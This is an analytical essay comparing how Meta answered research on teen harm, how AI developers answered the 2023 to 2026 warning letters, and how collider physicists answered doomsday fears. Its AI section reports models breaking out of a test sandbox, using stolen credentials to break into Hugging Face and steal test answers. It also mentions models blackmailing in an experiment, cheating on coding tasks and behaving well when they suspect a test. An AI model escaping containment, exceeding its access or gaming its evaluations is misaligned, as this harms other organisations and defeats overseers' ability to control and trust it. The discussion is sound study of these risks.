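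In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen on a stronger test, called Project Mercury. According to internal documents, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) describes a legal brief alleging that Meta halted the work and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee allegedly asked whether keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. The plaintiffs say Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

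Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped because the method was flawed. He said the study was only a pilot, and that it showed people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. This objection is sound, since people know when they have given up Facebook. But the researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, and checked whether those who expected no change also improved. Meta let academics run a much larger experiment that year, so it was not avoiding the question altogether.

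### The scientific dispute

Respectable research supports Mosseri's "quite small" claim. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of reasonable ways, depending on which questions they use to measure well-being and which other facts about a child they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran many of these analyses instead of picking one. They found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with well-being, and eating potatoes had one nearly as strong.

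A share of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If teenagers were divided into heavy and light users, and also into a happier and an unhappier half, about 53% of the heavy users would fall in the unhappier half, against 47% of the light users. The gap is modest, but if technology caused it, it would matter because there are so many teenagers. The surveys can't show that it did, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

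Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, psychologists who think social media has greatly harmed teenagers, objected that "technology" included television and computers. They argue that the correlation is closer to 0.15 or 0.2 for girls and social media alone. With the same division, a correlation of 0.2 would put 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users in the unhappier half.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and the rest felt about the same. The percentages are rough because the sample was so small, but a product with an average effect near zero could still make millions of people unhappy.

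Experiments are better than surveys at separating cause from effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. In a larger experiment in 2020, which Meta funded and helped run, a team including Allcott compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for one week. Luca Braghieri and colleagues used a natural experiment, the gradual spread of Facebook to American colleges from 2004. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

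| What changed | People | Effect on mood or mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook, 2018 | about 1,700 adults | 0.09 better |
| Six weeks without Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 adults | 0.06 better |
| Six weeks without Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 adults | 0.04 better |
| Facebook arrives at a college, from 2004 | college students | 0.085 worse |

An improvement of 0.06 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people past about two of the others. The effects are small, and some of the improvement may come from people expecting to feel better. But none of these studies tested children, and the experiments removed individuals from a network that everyone else still used. If a girl is unhappy because all her friends arrange their social lives on Instagram, leaving it by herself may make her lonelier. The college study avoids that problem, but Facebook in 2004 had no endless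 feed of videos.

In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies published *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. The committee concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. But it found ways social media could harm or help some of them, and it wanted companies to give researchers better access to data. An official at Meta could fairly cite the report against someone who says the science is settled, but not as evidence that Instagram is safe.

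Newer studies disagree about whether heavier social media use predicts later depression. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child's use rose, symptoms of depression tended to rise the following year, but more depression did not predict more use later. Researchers at the University of Manchester, who followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later. In December 2025, Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms. If enough of them comply, the ban may eventually show what happens when a whole group of friends leaves together.

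Meta also discussed influencing the debate, and may have tried to. Notes about getting academics to "disavow" and "turn against" Haidt became public in a court filing in October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The notes date from March 2023 and may record early ideas. UA.News' *Meta discussed a way to turn academics against psychologist Haidt* says nobody knows whether the company carried them out. In *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco*, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) writes that Meta hoped to shape the questions the National Academies would study, but she does not show that it succeeded.

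The evidence does not show that Meta bought off Haidt's scientific critics. One executive hoped that "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, would write a hostile piece. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, quotes Gelman as saying that nobody at the company had ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book harshly, also denied that Meta had approached her, and Heer found no direct mention of her in the notes.

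Readers still have reason to check studies for ties to the industry. O'Connor and her collaborators report that at least half of the prominent social media research they examined had ties to technology companies that should have been disclosed, and many of these were not. Such a tie is a reason to look closely at a study's methods, but like any evidence of motive, it can't show that the results are wrong. Because of Meta's notes, readers may now suspect honest sceptics who reached the company's preferred conclusion without its help.

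### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading New Mexico consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each (ConsumerAffairs, *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*). The state had asked for about $2 billion (Los Angeles Times, *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million*, 2026).

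The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become anxious and depressed after using Instagram and YouTube throughout her childhood. The jurors found, by ten votes to two, that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and YouTube said it was a streaming platform, not a social media site.

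In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid later found that Meta had created a public nuisance and compared the harm to factory pollution. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, which brought the total to $942 million, and to change how its apps treat teenagers. Mint's *Trouble mounts for Meta* reports that Meta said it would appeal that ruling too.

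In August 2026, in the second week of another trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to about $17 billion. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. That is a sensible reason to want rules for every company, and Meta accepted limits on its own apps without waiting for the others.

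Later cases have produced few further findings. Snap settled at the start of November, just before opening statements in what would have been the second Los Angeles trial. The other companies had already settled with the same two plaintiffs. The first school district due to go to trial settled too, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). These settlements keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out.

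### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

The March verdicts came in civil cases, in which jurors generally decide only whether a claim is more likely than not. Eisenstat nonetheless calls the verdicts "guilty" and says they proved Meta's responsibility beyond a doubt.

The jurors also answered different questions from the ones scientists ask. New Mexico could win by showing that Meta misled people about safety and exposed children to predators, even if Instagram does not make the average teenager depressed. The harm is clear without a correlational study when an adult sends a sexual message to a 13-year-old. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the science behind the verdicts. That argument applies more to the Los Angeles case, where the central question was whether the apps had harmed one person's mental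 health.

Statistics about averages could not have settled that case for either side. In the earlier figures, 53% of heavy users and 47% of light users fall in the unhappier half. If technology causes the whole gap, only 6 in every 53 unhappy heavy users, or about 11%, are unhappy because of it. A plaintiff with no other evidence should lose, but K.G.M. had evidence about her own life, and her lawyers had years of company documents. The jury may have been right about her even if most unhappy teenagers would be just as unhappy without Instagram.

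Some of the most memorable documents were about what Meta wanted rather than what its products did. One, quoted in the Hindustan Times, says that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". That is good evidence that the company was pursuing children, but not that the app made them ill. Lawyers and advocates also emphasized Meta's research on addiction. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *The Jury Has Spoken on Big Tech. Now It's US Lawmakers' Turn*, mentions a Meta survey in which 85% of clinicians said that social media can be addictive. But a clinician could agree with that after seeing one patient, and experts have no agreed definition of social media addiction.

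The Los Angeles verdict is probably weak evidence that social media causes widespread harm, because a jury that saw an unhappy young woman and many embarrassing emails might well have found against the companies even if the harm were not widespread. The studies that came out in court are better evidence than the verdicts of whether social media harms teenagers in general.

### The legal risk of doing research

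The Los Angeles jury assigned 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The Hindustan Times attributes the split to the fact that most of the internal documents at the trial came from Meta. Instagram may instead have done K.G.M. more harm than YouTube did. But another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company would save money by not studying its users.

The battery company would face the same temptation not to test. The engineer who put the chance of a defect at 3% should have been willing to give up nearly half a unit for a cold-chamber test, which the pack had about a 7.5% chance of failing. But if a failed test would add more than about 6 units to what the company later had to pay in court, the company would do better not to test. Its customers would then keep charging the pack in winter without anyone knowing whether it was safe.

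Meta's staff seem to have faced this problem. O'Connor says the unsealed documents record researchers' frustration that lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only social support and positive outcomes. In 2025 former employees told the Senate that after Haugen's leak, lawyers had begun vetting and blocking research on children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022, including some about young people's safety. That count leaves out any studies that the lawyers turned down or that researchers never proposed.

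Companies can also keep doing research but stop releasing it. A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its research on users, because the leak had shown how people could misinterpret it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). People did misread the "one in three" slide, but partly because they saw it in a leak, without the survey questions or the other eleven results.

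Courts can hardly ignore what a company knew, because hiding a danger deserves a heavier penalty than missing one. Legislators could instead discourage ignorance by requiring companies to test for certain harms or to let outsiders do it. The August settlement partly does this, as it will let an independent auditor see Meta's raw data and internal documents to check whether the company is keeping its promises. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Researchers like McCoy may therefore still have to pose as 13-year-olds to find out what happens to users that age.

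## AI developers' replies to warnings, from the 2023 letters to 2026

The people who warned AI developers about catastrophe in 2023 were mostly worried about systems that nobody had built yet. That left more room for honest disagreement than there was over Instagram, where researchers who suspected harm to teenagers could study teenagers who used it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, though most people first saw it about a week later. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They quoted OpenAI's own remark that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and replied, "That point is now." They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they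 wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit them.

More than 1,100 people initially signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Fortune (2023). By August 2026 the Institute counted 31,810 signatures.

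No laboratory paused as the letter asked. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early draft of the letter, not to agree to a pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter.

### Answering the warning or the request

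The letter warned that developers were building systems they could not understand or control, and asked them to stop for six months. A developer can accept the warning and still refuse the request, and many of the first replies addressed only the request.

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) collected remarks from Aaron Levie, head of the cloud-storage company Box, and Andrew Ng, founder of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. Fortune (2023) quotes what Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reuters the following Monday. On 7 April, Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. Altman replied at an MIT event on 13 April, and Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reports that he agreed with parts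 of the letter. The table sorts these replies and a few later ones from people already mentioned.

| Builder and date | Reply | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Levie, 29 March 2023 | "There are no literal proposals in the actual moratorium" | Rebuttal of the request |
| Ng, March 2023 | "There is no realistic way to implement a moratorium" without governments | Necessity |
| Ng, March 2023 | Governments would be pausing technologies "they don't understand" | Standing |
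| Gates, 3 April 2023 | "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges" | Necessity |
| LeCun, 7 April 2023 | "a new wave of obscurantism" | Label |
| LeCun, 7 April 2023 | Bengio has different politics and is "motivated by those beliefs" | Motive |
| Ng, 7 April 2023 | "I don't see any realistic risk of AI escape" | Rebuttal of the warning |
| Altman, 13 April 2023 | "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" | Rebuttal of the request |
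| Andreessen, June 2023 | Some who warn are "bootleggers" | Motive |
| Sacks, August 2025 | "the Doomer narratives were wrong" | Label, with reasons |
| Huang, September 2026 | "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" | Motive |

Levie's rebuttal was wrong, because the letter proposed outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, labels for AI-made content and legal liability for harm. Gates objected to asking one group to pause, but the signatories had asked all the important developers. His point about enforcement was stronger, because a worldwide pause would need companies everywhere to agree.

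Altman's complaint was fair. There was no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", so developers could not be sure which work to stop. But OpenAI knew more about this than almost anyone and could have suggested a measure. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the amount of computing power needed to train a model, which would also have worked for a pause.

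LeCun gently questioned Bengio's motives. He called Bengio a very good friend and said they disagreed about whether it is bad for companies to control a technology for profit. That disagreement may explain why Bengio signed and LeCun didn't, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of them was right.

### How LeCun and Ng's arguments have fared

LeCun and Ng mostly offered arguments rather than name-calling, and because they were talking about the future, some of what they said can be compared with what happened.

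Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026. They found an unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet. Then they used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they looked for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

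In 2023, Ng compared AI with viruses, which can leak from a laboratory and spread, and said AI escape was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". If escape means getting out of where the developer meant to keep the system, he was wrong within about three years. But he meant a much bigger event, in which an AI outwits billions of people trying to stop it from killing them. Nothing like that happened, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

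He also argued that governments and companies could switch off a harmful system fairly quickly, unlike a virus. This claim has held up better. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, and export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks earlier in the summer. However, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. A developer can't switch off a system it doesn't know is misbehaving, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

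LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research, because he thought research would make the technology safer. But the break-in happened during an internal test, and OpenAI said it had never meant to release the prototype, so a rule that covered only products would not have applied.

He also thought that AI systems would have no wish to dominate people, because that wish is a trait of social species and engineers don't have to build it in. He may be right. The models that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so only to get a good score, which suggests that a system can do serious damage without any wish to dominate.

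Ng and LeCun both expected human-level AI to take decades, though LeCun had no doubt that it would come. Ng asked what good a short pause could do at the start of a 50-year journey. The question was reasonable on his forecast, since six months is 1% of 50 years. In July 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, was plausible within two years. A six-month pause would take up a quarter of that time. Ng could still be right, but many people who build these systems no longer plan on having decades.

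LeCun's evidence was that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas engineers with vast amounts of data still had no car that could drive itself everywhere. Learning to drive may have been a good test of human-like intelligence, but it was a poor test of danger, because a model doesn't need to drive to break into a company. LeCun also said that language models "can't really plan", which is hard to reconcile with a break-in that took several steps, each dependent on the one before. He expected developers to need new ideas as well as larger models. They have since added a good deal to the methods behind GPT-4, including much more training by trial and error, so he may have been partly right that new methods were needed and wrong about how soon they would matter.

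He compared safety work on superintelligent AI with designing seatbelts for a car that didn't exist. Some safety work does have to wait until such AI exists, but tools for two countries to check each other's use of computing power depend on chips and data centres, which existed in 2023. Three years later, more than a thousand AI employees complained that the world still had no such tools.

LeCun was right that OpenAI's lead would not last. By 2026 Chinese models that anyone could download were closing the gap with the best American ones. Both men also warned, correctly, that a pause would delay useful products, but nobody can say how much would have been lost, because the pause never happened.

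An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial caused real harm, the developer should stop that product, but that nobody should ban all AI research. The Future of Life Institute had pointed out a week earlier, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the letter did not ask for such a ban. LeCun deserves credit for naming a condition in advance.

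### Critics who disliked the letter, and signers who half-disliked it

Some of the letter's fiercest opponents were also critics of the AI companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors called the letter "fearmongering and AI hype" in a reply published by DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru founded. They said the letter distracted people from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of artists' work and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

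The letter's first footnote cited a paper by these four researchers as evidence that AI could be dangerous. Bender replied that the risks in that paper had "never been about 'too powerful AI'", VentureBeat reports. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

The letter was mostly about future systems, as these critics said, but DAIR went too far in claiming that it addressed none of the current harms. The signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and DAIR itself approved of their proposal to label AI-made content. The critics also used the label "longtermist" for people who give great weight to the distant future. Both groups wanted regulators to have more power over the same few companies, though a developer might conclude from their dispute that the outsiders couldn't agree and so could be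 ignored.

Many signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause were less worried about extinction than their critics or AI developers assumed. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents worried about misinformation, jobs and the power of large companies, and wanted the attention of developers, regulators and the public. One thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

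This student paper was not peer reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people emailed for it did not contribute. But its findings match LeCun's earlier guess that few signers believed AI would suddenly wipe out humanity. The 31,810 signatures are therefore weak evidence that AI will kill everyone, but better evidence that many informed people thought developers were moving too fast. A reply that addressed only extinction left most of these signers' worries unanswered.

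### The extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the pause letter. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google, after a decade there, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. He said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, a view much like Ng's. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so it would be hard to accuse him of a grudge.

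On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Goudarzi (2023) counts more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. Fortune (2023) noted that the 22-word statement hardly had more technical nuance than the letter Altman had criticised in April. Unlike the letter, the statement didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything.

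The three companies whose leaders signed the statement putting AI risk beside nuclear war kept building AI. It would be odd to call this discounting if the leaders meant what they signed, since they gave the risk plenty of weight. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence that they meant it. Altman's earlier record is better evidence of his sincerity, since he was recommending Bostrom's book before he had an AI company. In February 2023 he had also written that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

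A company's sacrifices are a better guide to how seriously it takes a risk. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work out how to control superintelligent AI. Keeping this promise would have been expensive, but OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, to some controversy, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The companies also took less expensive steps, such as letting outsiders test their models.

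The developers could defend themselves with the break-even argument, that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. This argument can justify carrying on, but a company that relies on it ought to say what evidence would make it stop. In May 2023 none of the three had published a list of dangerous abilities that would lead it to halt training. Anthropic published its first policy on this in September, and the others followed. "Assent without much action" seems the fairest description of the companies' response in spring 2023, and the later policies brought them somewhat closer to a defensible position.

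### A builder's rebuttal at full length

Most of the replies in the table are a sentence or two long, but *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a full essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, is trying to create the training data needed to fully automate software engineering. They stand to gain if AI advances quickly and to lose if governments follow the book's advice, so readers have reason to check whether they describe the book fairly.

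Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's training methods will give AI systems strange goals, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues complain that their book supports this with parables instead of evidence. The book's online appendix does list some bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail in an experiment, cheating at coding tasks and antisemitic rants. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours, so they can't show that AI has alien motives. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring, because a superintelligent system with a human blackmailer's motives would also be dangerous.

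Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly answers are poor evidence of its motives, since its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

Suppose a model with dangerous motives would misbehave in 2% of tests, and a harmless one in 1%. A single friendly result would multiply the odds of dangerous motives by 98/99, which barely changes them, while a single bad result would double them. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently give little weight to one friendly answer and worry about one case of blackmail. But 100 friendly results in a row would cut the odds to a little over a third of their original level, unless the model detected that it was being tested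 and behaved well for that reason. To make their theory testable, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say roughly how often a dangerous model should misbehave today, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for that.

Barnett and colleagues also attack the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped human beings to have children, yet people use contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target similarly. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values around him. This weakens the comparison considerably, but training can still miss its target if a developer rewards the wrong thing. For example, a model rewarded for correct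 answers on a test may learn to steal them.

Finally, the book claims that engineers will get only one try, because a system that can defeat humanity will not allow a second. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which developers can find and fix faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The longer those stages last, the more reassuring this is. Erdil had told Transformer that AI models were very far from doing even "fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously". In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. People still supervised that work, so the disclosure doesn't flatly contradict Erdil's statement, but the intermediate stages may be passing faster than he expected.

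Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science". They explain what they mean by theology and use the word after making their case, so their rebuttal doesn't depend on it. They are rebutting the claim that doom is nearly certain, and somebody who puts the chance at 5% could accept nearly all of their argument. They also call two dangers plausible, flattery and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating. Eight months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

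### When the warnings came from inside

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation because confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

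On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

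In an open letter, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, in case the world needed them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and quotes an estimate that the signatories made up about 4% of the three companies' staff. Other employees may not have heard of the letter in time to sign it.

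Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. It opens with the statement that AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes.

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon destroy humanity. On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working within each company, agreement among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first, which is the least burdensome for a company. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

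### Why the 2026 letter got a warmer reception

Developers may have listened in 2026 because the people warning them were colleagues, which would fit the research on criticism from insiders and outsiders. But the documents differed in other ways too, and those differences could also explain the response.

| Document | Mainly from | Request | Response of the leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Outsiders | Stop training larger models for six months | None paused |
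| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Outsiders and heads of AI companies | Treat the risk as a global priority | Three company heads signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Outsiders | Ban superintelligence for now | The same three did not sign |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI employees | Build tools for a possible slowdown | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The developers supported the two requests that were easy for them to meet and rejected the two that would have been a heavy burden. The two documents from 2023 are the most useful to compare because an outside nonprofit organised each, they appeared about two months apart, and AI hardly changed in between. Altman criticised the first and signed the second. Hinton's resignation came between them and may have had some influence, but the second document's milder request seems a likelier explanation.

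Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the 2026 letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the company was partly endorsing its own words rather than responding to an outside warning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

The evidence had changed as well. In 2023 a developer could dismiss the idea of an AI system breaking out and attacking another company as science fiction. By the time the employees published their letter, this had happened, earlier that same month. Anthropic had also revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Even someone who had weighed the 2023 warnings correctly should have been more worried by July 2026, regardless of who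 was giving the warning.

OpenAI paused some of its training that summer after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause was closer to what the 2023 signatories had wanted than anything in the employees' letter. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

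## When builders were right to dismiss a warning

False alarms leave fewer records than disasters do, which can badly skew a reader's sense of how often warnings are right. Someone who has read about thalidomide and Three Mile Island may wrongly conclude that builders should always give way to a warning.

Suppose critics warn about 100 products and are right about 20. Historians later write about 15 of the 20 real dangers but only 2 of the 80 false alarms. Someone who read all 17 histories would find the critics right in 15 of them, or 88%, although they were right about only 20% of the products.

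The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* contains 34 case histories, only 5 of which describe precautionary actions.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer list of 31 warnings that had caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. Judging them by how they looked a generation later, he found 18 valid and 13 not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. His list leaves out warnings that people ignored so completely that no controversy followed, so 18 in 31 isn't the true rate of valid warnings either.

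### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possible disaster, involving particles called strangelets, which he judged "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, questions about the collider then multiplied in the press.

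A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If a stable strangelet had a negative charge, it could attract nuclei and turn them into more of itself, until the whole planet was strange matter. A third fear was that a collision would tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

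Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine all three dangers (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016)). The four published their answer in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues). Much of it relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and the collider would add only about 200 billion. If such collisions could make empty space collapse, one of them would almost certainly have done it already.

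A similar argument about strangelets used the Moon. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface some 10<sup>28</sup> times without destroying it.

However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever it makes flies off at great speed and may break up. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Three other physicists tried to account for slow strangelets by considering collisions in open space, where the strangelets would eventually drift into new stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars, they put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran. But their estimate doesn't cover a strangelet that lasts long enough to do damage on Earth and decays before it can reach a star.

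Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, criticised these arguments. He noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their position after earlier criticism, and now admitted that observational limits could not rule out strangelets with sufficiently unlucky properties. The reviewers relied instead on theory. For strangelets to pose a danger, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to survive and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely, and Kent accepted that his criticisms did not affect the theoretical case.

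The Brookhaven panel knew the physics but was hardly neutral. The laboratory's director had picked the panel's members, and one of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment that would use the collider.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, raised similar fears before it started in 2008, this time mostly about black holes. Physicists had assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Then two physicists suggested using colliders to test that assumption, and critics reasonably asked what would happen if it was wrong.

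Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with an argument in three layers:

1. Several different theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate.
2. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays make, and it has survived.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to swallow it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

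Mangano worked at CERN. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council reviewed the laboratory's safety case and endorsed it.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

The physicists had answered the fear directly, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that any such answer may contain a mistake. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The full calculation is:

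chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

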